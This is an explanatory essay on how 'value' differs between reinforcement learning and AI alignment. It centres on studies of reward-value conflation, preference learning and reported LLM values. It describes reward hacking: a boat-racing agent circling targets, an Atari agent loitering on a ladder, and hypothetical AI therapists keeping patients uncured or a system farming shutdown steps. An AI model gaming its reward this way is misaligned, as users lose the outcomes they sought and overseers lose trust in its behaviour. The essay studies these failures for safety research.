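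The pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) went further and held that an end in one context is a means in another, so it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley developed this into the claim that all value is extrinsic. Zimmerman and Bradley reply that perhaps everything with intrinsic value also has extrinsic value, but that this would confirm that there are two kinds of value. Beardsley's position has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, because if every reward is 0 then every value is 0.

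Zimmerman and Bradley also point out that derived value adds nothing to the total value in the world. If A is good only because it leads to B, and B only because it leads to Z, then all the value belongs to Z, and a shorter route to Z would not add any. This is only partly true of value functions. The values of the Entrance and the Corridor add up to 18, while the rewards on the walk add up to only 9, because both values count the same prize. But a new door straight from the Entrance to the Exit, with the same reward of 10, would raise the value of the Entrance from 8 to 10. Half of that gain comes from avoiding the penalty and half from getting the prize a step sooner.

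### One scale or several

A value function gives every state a number, so any two states can be compared. A person's values may not allow every pair of options to be compared. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father, and neither seems better. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the job the better choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that neither option is better than the other and that they aren't equal either. Some philosophers accept this, while others think she hasn't worked out which is better.

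Reinforcement learning doesn't require a single scale either. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, uses rewards that are lists of numbers, one for each objective. Suppose the agent in the Corridor must also avoid waking somebody. Leaving might then score 8 for the prize and −3 for noise, while staying scores 0 on both, so neither option is better on both objectives. A designer can combine the scores by choosing weights, but she has to decide how much a person's sleep is worth, because the rewards don't determine that.

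Another difference is that the return is a sum of discounted rewards, whereas Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. A good joke, for example, is worth more than its set-up plus its punchline, and the same two parts in the wrong order are worth very little. A designer can allow for this by including the history in the state, so that the reward for the punchline depends on what came before it. Not all philosophers agree with Moore, and Zimmerman and Bradley describe Fred Feldman's attempt to show that the value of a whole world is a sum. This contrast is therefore weaker than the one between forecasts and standards.

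### When reward and value coincide

In some tasks, the value of an action equals its expected immediate reward. This is true when the discount factor is 0, because the return is then just the next reward. It is also true at any discount factor if the task ends after one step, because there are no later rewards.

Some methods for training chatbots treat a whole answer as a single action, which makes the task one step long. The user's question is the state, the chatbot produces an answer, a reward model scores it, and the task ends. The value of each answer is then its score. The question's value is the average score of the answers the chatbot would give. If the chatbot is equally likely to give an answer that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.3, the question has a value of 0.6. Other methods treat each word or piece of a word as a separate action, so reward and value differ again. A half-written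 answer may have received no reward yet, but its value is the expected score of the finished answer.

The shaped rewards in the table are another such case. Every best value is 0, so the value of each action equals its immediate reward, provided the agent acts well afterwards. But a reader can no longer tell from those rewards that the goal was to get out. Reward and value can therefore be equal without either matching anything a person cares about. The chatbot's score has the same limitation, because it is only as good as the reward model that produced it.

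### Can experience correct a person's values?

An agent corrects its value estimates when the rewards turn out higher or lower than it predicted. People sometimes revise their values without any such surprise. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, later became an atheist and now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. She changed her mind about whether the rule matters, and nothing in the story suggests that she had expected a benefit from it that never came. Reflection may not change all of a person's values, however. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and Aronowitz argues that she therefore still values aspects of her former life.

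On another view, people also learn what is worth wanting by trying things. Suppose a man who has always valued solitude moves to a remote cottage and is miserable there. After a year he no longer thinks solitude is worth having for its own sake. His change of mind looks much like an agent lowering its estimate of a state's value after a run of poor rewards.

But perhaps he only ever wanted solitude because he expected it to make him happy. If so, he has learned that his prediction was wrong, and his final value, happiness, hasn't changed. This explanation is often right, but it covers every case only if people want everything else as a means to happiness, a view that most philosophers who have written on the question reject.

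If experience can also correct final values, the contrast in the last row of the comparison is one of degree, but the correction would still work differently. The task fixes the agent's reward, and a run of low rewards lowers its estimate regardless of how anyone interprets them. The man in the cottage has to interpret his misery. After a year of it, he could reasonably conclude either that solitude isn't worth having or that he hasn't yet learned to live alone.

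## What goes wrong when a system takes people's value estimates for rewards?

Suppose that Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables and chose them over ice cream only for her health. If her assistant records that she likes vegetables, it has treated a means as an end. In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant's estimate of her reward now includes a benefit she expects later, which belongs in a value instead.

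Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value, and they show that in some tasks a small amount of it leads to the worst possible behaviour. The error is a confusion of two quantities, so it would still happen if value functions had another name, unlike the misunderstandings caused by the shared word.

### Measuring the mixture

Let r be the reward function that expresses what the person wants for its own sake, V∗ the values under a best policy, and r̂ ("r hat") the reward function that the system has learned. The learned reward conflates the other two if

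c r̂ + k = (1 − b) r + b V∗

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some b above 0 and no greater than 1. The number b is the degree of conflation. At b = 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts true reward to one part value, and at b = 1 the value function has replaced the reward entirely. The formula includes c and k because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to which policy is best in the tasks that Marklund and colleagues study.

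Those tasks go on forever, and a policy's score is its average reward per step. There is no discount factor to keep the sum of future rewards finite, so the value function gives each state a relative value, which adds up how far each later reward is above or below the best long-run average. This measures how much total reward the agent gains or loses by starting in that state.

### A toll and a prize

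The paper's central example has three states: a common state where the agent spends most of its time (Waiting), an instrumental goal (the Toll) and a terminal goal (the Prize). The rewards are 0 for Waiting, −1 for the Toll and a large number M for the Prize. In Waiting and at the Toll, the agent can stay or move. An attempt to leave Waiting succeeds with a small probability ε on each step. Moving from the Toll always leads to the Prize, and after the Prize the agent returns to Waiting.

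With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the paper's formulas imply that a round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in Waiting, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The average reward is therefore 19/17, or about 1.12 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the Toll and stays there, earning −1 on every step.

If Waiting has a relative value of 0, the Toll has a relative value of 16.8. An agent at the Toll has already got through a wait that takes 15 steps on average, and each step is worth 19/17. The Prize has a relative value of 18.9, which is 20 minus the average for the one step spent there. The Toll thus has the lowest reward of the three states and nearly the highest value. Mixing a little of the value into the reward has this effect:

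| b | Learned reward for Waiting, Toll, Prize | Learned average for round trips | Learned average for staying at the Toll | True average of the winning policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −1, 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.78, 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0, 2.55, 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 | −1 |
| 1 | 0, 16.76, 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

When b is below about 0.126, an agent that maximizes the learned reward behaves perfectly. Above that, it stays at the Toll forever, and the true average drops from the best possible to the worst possible.

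The Prize has the highest learned reward in every row, but the agent can reach it only about once in 17 steps, while it can collect the Toll's learned reward on every step. Once the Toll's learned reward exceeds a sixteenth of the Prize's, the agent collects more learned reward by staying at the Toll.

The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the learned reward earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.002. "Slight" conflation here means slight compared with the prize. At that threshold, the Toll's learned reward is about +1 instead of −1, an error that is small next to 1,000 but large enough to turn a negative reward positive.

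Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a task sensitive in this way. Some states have high rewards, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have high values and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

An agent can gain from a conflated reward by standing still or going in circles, because it collects the reward again on every step. Potential-based reward shaping, which also gives extra reward for making progress, prevents this, so conflation's resemblance to shaping doesn't make it harmless or helpful. Designers who write rewards by hand can make the same mistake. Marklund and colleagues recall a boat-racing game from 2016 in which the agent received reward for hitting targets along the course, and learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the lap.

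### How comparisons put value into the reward

When designers learn a reward function from people, they commonly show somebody two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and repeat this many times. They then train a reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, on the assumption that

P( A preferred to B ) = σ( total r̂ in A − total r̂ in B )

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Researchers call the total reward within a clip its partial return. In this formula, the preference depends only on what the clips show, not on what might happen next.

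People probably judge clips partly by what they expect to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of someone who compares two stretches of a chess game and cares only about winning. She will often choose the one in which her side captures the queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. A reward model trained on her choices without accounting for that expectation will treat capturing queens as rewarding in itself. Marklund and Van Roy also note that Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work popularized the standard method, had already found learned reward functions that reflect anticipated rewards.

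Their own model of choice scores each clip differently, by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value the person assigns to the state where the clip ends. "Bootstrapped" means that an estimate stands in for the part of the future nobody has seen.

Marklund and colleagues' second theorem shows that, from someone who chooses like this, the standard method learns a reward equal to the person's value function plus a constant, instead of the true reward. The theorem assumes four conditions: each clip shows a single move from one state to the next, both clips in a pair start in the same state, the pairs link all the states to one another directly or through a chain, and the amount of data is unlimited.

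To prove this, suppose one clip goes from s to s′ and the other from s to s″. The person compares r(s) + V(s′) with r(s) + V(s″), so r(s) cancels and her choice depends on V(s′) − V(s″). The standard method models the same choice as depending on r̂(s′) − r̂(s″). With unlimited data, the two differences must be equal for every pair, and the chain of pairs extends this equality to all states.

In the example with the Toll, she compares a clip in which the agent stays in Waiting with one in which it reaches the Toll. She prefers the second by a margin of 16.8, and the method records that margin as the Toll's reward. A third theorem shows that an agent trained on the resulting rewards earns −1 on every step whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/15 the threshold is about 1.08, so the prize only has to be slightly larger than the toll.

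No real dataset would meet the condition of unlimited data. With a margin of 16.8, she would choose the other clip only about once in 19 million comparisons under the formula, so nobody could measure the margin accurately. This inaccuracy probably offers little protection, because the agent stays at the Toll as long as the Toll's learned lead over Waiting is more than a sixteenth of the Prize's, and a rough estimate would usually satisfy that. The restriction to single moves matters more. Marklund and colleagues write that longer clips produce a blend of reward and value and also lead to severe misalignment, but their theorem doesn't cover longer clips.

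### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known case that looks like conflation comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents started from recorded human play and then learned from a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. The researchers normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, but in one set of experiments they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three of the games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent did much worse, with its true score collapsing while the reward predicted by the model climbed.

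In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. In a video of one run, it climbs to the top of the ladder and stays there. Marklund and colleagues observe that the learned reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder, and take this to suggest conflation. The game also has the two features they consider dangerous: the agent can collect reward at the top rung indefinitely, and finishing the level ends the game.

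The ladder example illustrates well what an agent does with a reward model that rewards getting close, but it is weak evidence that people's expectations produce such models. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips by their actual game score. The frozen model for Montezuma's Revenge probably came from such a run, because the researchers took it from a successful one and human feedback had failed in that game. A program that counts points has no expectations about what comes next, so something else must have attached reward to the ladder. One possibility is that the model learns only which clip was better overall, not which moments earned the points, so it gives some of the credit to the moments just before a reward.

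In the more relevant runs, which used human judges, Ibarz and colleagues told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Human feedback did clearly worse than the program's feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was also because the game is very sensitive to labelling errors and the judges penalized deaths, which the score ignores. Human feedback did better only in Beamrider, where Ibarz and colleagues think the judges' implicit shaping probably helped.

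They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. If judges keep comparing clips during training, they soon see the agent loitering and can favour other clips. This is a practical defence, but it requires judges who can recognize the problem and an agent that is still in training.

### From games to therapists

Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases outside games. In the first, a company trains an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, using choices between transcripts of sessions by professional therapists. In the usual treatment, a patient resists a compulsion, such as washing her hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. A short abstention is a promising sign, so the learned reward function rewards it. A cured patient stops coming and generates no more reward. The highest-scoring policy may therefore be to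 produce repeated short abstentions without ever curing anyone. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then optimize for some other intermediate step.

In the second case, people want the system to shut down. Steps toward shutting down are useful to them, so a reward based on their value estimates rewards those steps, and the system can collect more reward by continuing to take them than by finishing. This differs from the familiar worry that an AI system will avoid being switched off because it needs to be running to achieve almost any goal.

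Nobody has established how far the three-state result generalizes, so it's unclear whether either case is realistic. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V∗. The first theorem covers only their example, and they leave to future work a broader theorem and a study of how often the problem occurs in practice. The third theorem also assumes that the person's value estimates are correct. If they aren't, the learned reward will contain her mistakes about the world as well as her expectations.

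The problem also matters less for chatbots that give a single answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most training of language models on human feedback involves one-step decisions, for which the competing models of choice are effectively equivalent. A judge may still prefer a piece of medical advice because she expects it to send the patient to a doctor, and a one-step model can't represent that expectation separately. But the formal result applies more directly to agents that work through long tasks.

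### Scoring moves instead of states

Another line of work reaches a much milder conclusion from a similar starting point. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge clips by how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. An earlier paper by Knox and others had found that this assumption fits real human choices better than partial return does. The quantity involved is the optimal advantage of an action:

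A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

The optimal advantage function, A∗, is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other. If people choose by advantage and the designers assume that they choose by partial return, the reward model will learn an approximation of A∗, and the designers will use that approximation as a reward.

Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the model has learned A∗ exactly. The best policies stay the same, and the agent can find them by looking one step ahead. In the earlier Corridor example, the shaped rewards with potentials equal to the best values are the optimal advantages for that task. In the Toll example, the same formulas as before give an advantage of −2.12 for staying at the Toll and 0 for moving on, so an agent that maximizes advantage moves on.

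This result differs from that of Marklund and colleagues partly because the learned functions have different inputs. Marklund and colleagues' reward model assigns a number to each state, so it can score the Toll as a promising place to be, but it can't separately score the decision to stay there. The model that Knox and colleagues study assigns a number to each action in each state, so it can give staying a low score and leaving a high one. Ibarz and colleagues left the agent's actions out of their reward model, which may have made loitering easier to reward.

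Errors in the learned advantages can still produce a bad policy. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so the data don't determine the constant. Suppose the learned advantages in the Corridor example are all 2 too high. Staying at the Entrance then gives 1.2 on every step, which is worth 12 with a discount factor of 0.9. Walking straight out is worth only 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so the agent never leaves.

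Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in 90 small grid tasks with simulated preferences. They looked at loops, which are routes that bring the agent back to where it started. If some loop has a positive total under the learned function, an agent that treats the function as a reward will avoid finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will tend to finish, whether or not it should. In 75 of 1,080 runs, this agent performed differently from one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of those 75 runs. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task with zero reward reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

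Their preferred solution is to use the learned numbers as advantages and take the highest-scoring action in each state. In the Corridor example this gives the right behaviour despite the error, because the correct action still scores higher, at 2 against 1.2. They add that chatbot training already works much like this. Designers treat each reply as if it were the whole task. In a long conversation that is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but if they are advantages, choosing the best reply one turn at a time is correct, because advantages already take later turns into account.

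### Learning the reward and the expectation separately

An advantage function rates actions under particular beliefs about how the world works. If those beliefs are wrong, the ratings will be wrong too. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with an example in which a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will approve of a move to the left. If a system correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, and assumes that she does too, it will infer that she wants the robot to go left.

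To fix this, they propose fitting two functions to the choices instead of one. The probability of preferring a clip depends on the sum of r̂ over the clip plus V̂ at its final state, and training adjusts both functions together. V̂ then captures her mistaken hopes for the left edge, leaving r̂ to represent the goal.

The data can separate r̂ from V̂ because a state counts toward r̂ when the clip passes through it and toward V̂ when the clip ends there. In the Toll example, one clip might run Toll, Toll, Prize and another Waiting, Toll, Prize. Both end at the Prize, so the expected future cancels out. The clips then differ only in having one step at the Toll or one in Waiting, a reward difference of 1, so the person should prefer the second clip 73% of the time. That preference reveals the Toll's true reward, which comparisons of single moves did not show.

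Marklund and Van Roy prove an "alignment theorem". It assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Under these assumptions, any pair of functions that reproduces her choices between clips contains a reward function that correctly ranks complete futures, even if the futures she imagines are unrealistic.

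They tested the method on simulated people. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so their choices differed. The method recovered the same reward function from either set of choices, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took roughly 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was considerably slower when expectations had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square. Such pairs would be harder to arrange in a realistic task, where two clips rarely end in the same situation.

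The method tolerates some error about how people choose. If people judge only what they see, V̂ can be zero everywhere and the method still learns the right reward. But if they judge by advantage and have false beliefs about the world, it fails, as the other methods do. This matters because Knox and colleagues argue that advantage better describes human choices. The simulated people also followed the assumed formula exactly and could see everything the robot did.

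Later work has mostly tried other approaches. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the formula and try to change how people judge. Their subjects learned the scoring rules of a delivery game on a grid and then compared clips. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, some saw each clip's partial return and others saw its shortfall from the best play. In another, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught subjects to calculate one of these quantities. Both methods brought choices closer to the intended formula. Training people to judge by partial return, which should keep expectations out of their judgments, carried over to an unfamiliar game. Training on the shortfall didn't, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. However, the reward functions learned from the people trained on partial return performed comparatively poorly. Rewording the question helped only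 in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the bootstrapped return to future work. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model of choice that lies between partial return and shortfall and includes a version of the Q function, on the grounds that people who watch a clip can predict what comes next. It accounts for expectations but doesn't use a reward model, so it can't show whether r̂ and V̂ diverge when real people make the choices.

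## Which misunderstandings does the shared word invite?

The agent would stay at the Toll no matter what engineers called its numbers. Only people make the other mistakes, which happen because several phrases mean one thing in reinforcement learning and another in alignment or a neighbouring field.

| Phrase | In reinforcement learning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Estimating a value function from experience | Getting a machine to learn human values |
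| Value alignment | No settled meaning, though a newcomer might guess "accurate value estimates" | Getting an AI system to act in line with human values |
| Value model | The critic, a network that predicts the return | A description of what people value, as in the "thick models of value" that Edelman and colleagues propose |
| Value function | The expected return from a state under a policy | A person's valuation of outcomes, or a decision analyst's scoring of outcomes that are certain |

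The last row contains three different uses. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, pairs every outcome a person cares about with a number for how she would judge it, and calls the whole set her value function, V(o). He proposes this formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth to her in itself. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, given her beliefs. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. If she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, her expected value rises from −30 to −10. V(vaccinated) is therefore 20, although she places no value on the injection in itself.

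Like a value function in reinforcement learning, this V adds up the value of means and ends. But it has no policy, discount factor or sequence of steps, and it describes Miriam's psychology rather than the return under somebody's scoring rule. De Font-Reaulx assumes, for the purposes of his paper, that the AI's goal is to maximize its estimate of V. An engineer who mistook that estimate for a reward might give the machine 20 points each time Miriam had an injection, and the machine could then earn more points by continuing to inject her. De Font-Reaulx warns against confusing reward with value, but a reader who knows only the symbol V could miss the warning.

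Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several pros and cons, usually keep "value function" for outcomes that are certain and "utility function" for gambles. Suppose a man would be exactly twice as pleased with £100 as with £50, yet would rather have £50 for certain than toss a coin for £100 or nothing. His value function scores £100 at twice £50, but his utility function must score it at less than twice to represent his dislike of the gamble. The summary of RAND's *The Use of Utility in Multiattribute Utility Analysis* calls failing to observe this distinction a "frequent source of confusion", so the phrase can confuse people even where nobody is talking about AI.

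### A critic without values, and a chatbot without a critic

A chess program may have an excellent value function, which estimates the final result of the game. If the program loses a piece for nothing, the estimate drops at once, long before the game ends. The estimate has nothing to do with honesty or anyone's welfare, and few people would credit the program with ethics because of it. It is more tempting to infer ethics from a value function when the system is a chatbot, which talks fluently about right and wrong and may have been trained with a "value model".

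That value model is optional. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training chatbots, a critic predicts how well an answer will score, and the training favours answers that beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the training compares each score with the group:

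advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose one answer out of four is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

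GRPO doesn't train a network to predict values, so it can't estimate whether an unfinished answer is going well. People often describe it as reinforcement learning without a value function, but this is only roughly true. When a whole answer counts as one action, the group's average reward is an estimate of the question's value, so GRPO still uses a value in the technical sense.

It is hard to establish how common critics (learned value functions) are now. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that value functions "don't play a very prominent role" in what people do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives the release date as 25 November. Sutskever described a procedure in which a model takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps, is graded once at the end, and learns from that grade about every step.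 He said that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were "ostensibly" trained this way. Patel recalled the argument in DeepSeek's R1 paper that there are so many possible reasoning paths that a network may struggle to predict the result from partway along one. Sutskever thought this showed too little faith in deep learning, and expected value functions to be used again, "if not already".

This is one expert's hedged impression from late 2025. The leading companies don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't say how many of the models released in 2026 were trained with a critic.

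A critic used to train a chatbot serves only to improve the policy, which produces the text, so developers can leave the critic out of the finished product. A system that searches ahead, as many chess programs do, still uses its value estimates after training to compare possible moves. A developer could also use a critic to choose between a chatbot's possible continuations. If a system could have values only by containing a value function, most chatbots would probably have none, including many that a critic helped to train.

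### The values that researchers report in language models

Researchers nevertheless report values in chatbots, based on what the chatbots write and choose. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence an answer. For example, if a user complained that his job didn't suit him and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as valuing "personal agency".

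The study found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many of the frequent ones, such as clarity and thoroughness, resemble standards for good office work more than moral principles. Claude strongly resisted the user's apparent values in 3.0% of the conversations, often while refusing a harmful request, and it tended to state its ethical considerations more openly when it resisted.

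Huang and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to identify the values in its own conversations, and they acknowledge that it may be predisposed to see helpfulness. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, which makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't show that the labels match anything stable inside the model. Claude also expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of the supportive exchanges where the user had expressed one, and in some of these it may only have been echoing the user. The researchers define values by observable responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.

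Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a bolder claim. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ (mu) and a spread σ, and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

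P( x preferred to y ) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

In this formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. It is unrelated to the potential function in reward shaping, which is also written Φ. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of about 92% that the model chooses x.

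The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these values are alarming. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

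Their paper also contains a value function, which could mislead a hasty reader. They built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. One start might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starts should be worth 7 and 2. The researchers checked how closely each model's stated utilities followed this pattern for some choice of rewards at the endings. Larger models followed it more closely, and the pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

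This suggests that the models rate some situations as means to others. It does not show that a model contains a critic, because the researchers fitted the value function to the model's answers from outside. The test is also fairly easy to pass in any single scenario, because there are only four utilities to match and two rewards to adjust. The failure with unrealistic probabilities is therefore more persuasive. Mazeika and colleagues caution against a related mistake, saying that a reward model used in training should not be "conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

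Others doubt that the choices reveal coherent values. A forced choice allows no ties, so a model with no preference still has to pick something. Presenting each pair in both orders cancels a habit of picking the first option, but not every arbitrary habit. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model say it was indifferent. They also gave five leading models survey questions and changed only the order or format of the answer options. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In an experiment with 3,280 responses, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

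Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a more demanding test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The average pass rate over 16 model configurations was only 59.5%. Larger models did not always do better. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of comparisons, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. All three improved with reasoning, but the middle one still did best.

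However, the pass rate is a poor guide to how incoherent a model is. A single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, even if the preference otherwise rises steadily. A model whose preference doesn't change with the improvements can pass, because only a dip counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate at 80.1%, had a notably flat average curve. Ajayi and colleagues also report other measures showing that the quality of the outcome helped predict most models' choices. Their results count against the claim that larger models automatically have more coherent values, but are compatible with models having real, if untidy, preferences.

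These disagreements are about how stable the patterns are and whether "values" is a fair name for them. Information about a critic would not settle either question, because a model trained with PPO, which uses a critic, could give less consistent answers than one trained with GRPO, which does not.

### Does "maximizing value" recommend anything?

"The agent maximizes value" describes a calculation, but it can sound like praise. Roff complains about "loaded language" because researchers speak of utility functions, value functions and what an agent "ought to" do, then move on to "beneficial" or "value-aligned" AI as if the subject were the same. This gives the mathematics a moral authority that nobody has argued for. In Roff's view, designers who tell a machine to maximize reward have adopted, without saying so, a moral framework that they might reject if someone spelled it out.

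She anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in utilitarianism and in a utility function, and responds by tracing the concept's history. She says Bellman's dynamic programming built on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games and expected utility. Their idea of utility as a sign of preference goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who understood utility in terms of happiness. She concludes that the content of the concept "is the same in both instances".

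The usual reply is that a utility function in the economist's sense is, as de Font-Reaulx puts it, "merely a numerical way of representing a preference ranking". If a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent his ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −4. His preferences among gambles narrow the choice of numbers, but the scale still has no natural zero or unit, and the numbers don't measure pleasure. A sadist has a utility function too, and saying that he maximizes it doesn't imply approval. Bentham's utility, by contrast, is everyone's happiness, and it is supposed to determine which acts are right. The two concepts differ even if one descends from the other.

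In one of her examples, Roff imagines jumping a queue because her time seems worth more to her and it would bring her more pleasure. She presents this as an act utilitarian's reasoning, but an act utilitarian would also have to count the annoyance of everyone behind her. Someone who counts only her own pleasure is an egoist. A reinforcement learning agent that collects its own reward is closer to an egoist, unless the designer includes other people's welfare in the reward.

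The reply does not answer all of Roff's points. A utility function in economics describes preferences that somebody already has, whereas a designer's reward function shapes what the machine will do. Choosing a reward function is therefore a practical decision with moral consequences, and calling it "just numbers" doesn't remove them. Roff is right about this, and she also recognises that technical success carries no moral weight. She writes that even if an agent "aligns" its value function with what she values, this does not show whether its behaviour deserves praise, because she might be a misanthrope who enjoys pinching people. This point depends on distinguishing the two senses of "value", which her claim about shared content conflates.

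Roff's comparisons with utilitarianism are more useful when they concern maximizing than when they concern shared vocabulary. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its users any experience they wanted, and thought most people would refuse a life inside it. Computer scientists have described agents that would tamper with their own inputs to collect more reward, which Roff regards as the same problem. She suggests designing agents that can be satisfied with a limited amount of reward. Whether or not that would work, her suggestion would make equal sense if the value function had been called a forecast.

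Her paper shows how the language could encourage someone to infer that a machine acts well because it maximizes value, but it gives no example of a researcher who made that inference.

### Putting reward in the wrong place

Some slips are purely technical, such as confusing the value function with the reward function. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, writes that in reward hacking an agent exploits loopholes "in the value function to maximize its reward". The fault is ordinarily in the reward function, which measures something slightly different from what the designers want, so the agent can earn high reward without doing what they want.

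The Corridor example shows the difference. With the bonus for stepping from the Entrance to the Corridor, walking back and forth earns more reward than leaving, so an agent with a perfectly accurate value function would keep doing it. The loophole is in the reward rather than the agent's forecasts, and improving the forecasts would only help the agent exploit the bonus sooner.

Now suppose the rewards are the original ones, but the agent wrongly estimates that staying at the Entrance is worth 50. It stays, receives nothing, and its estimate falls to 47.5 after one update with a learning rate of 0.5. The estimate keeps falling until leaving looks better. Here the fault was in the value function, and experience corrected it. In the case with the bonus, experience strengthens the bad habit, so somebody has to change the reward.

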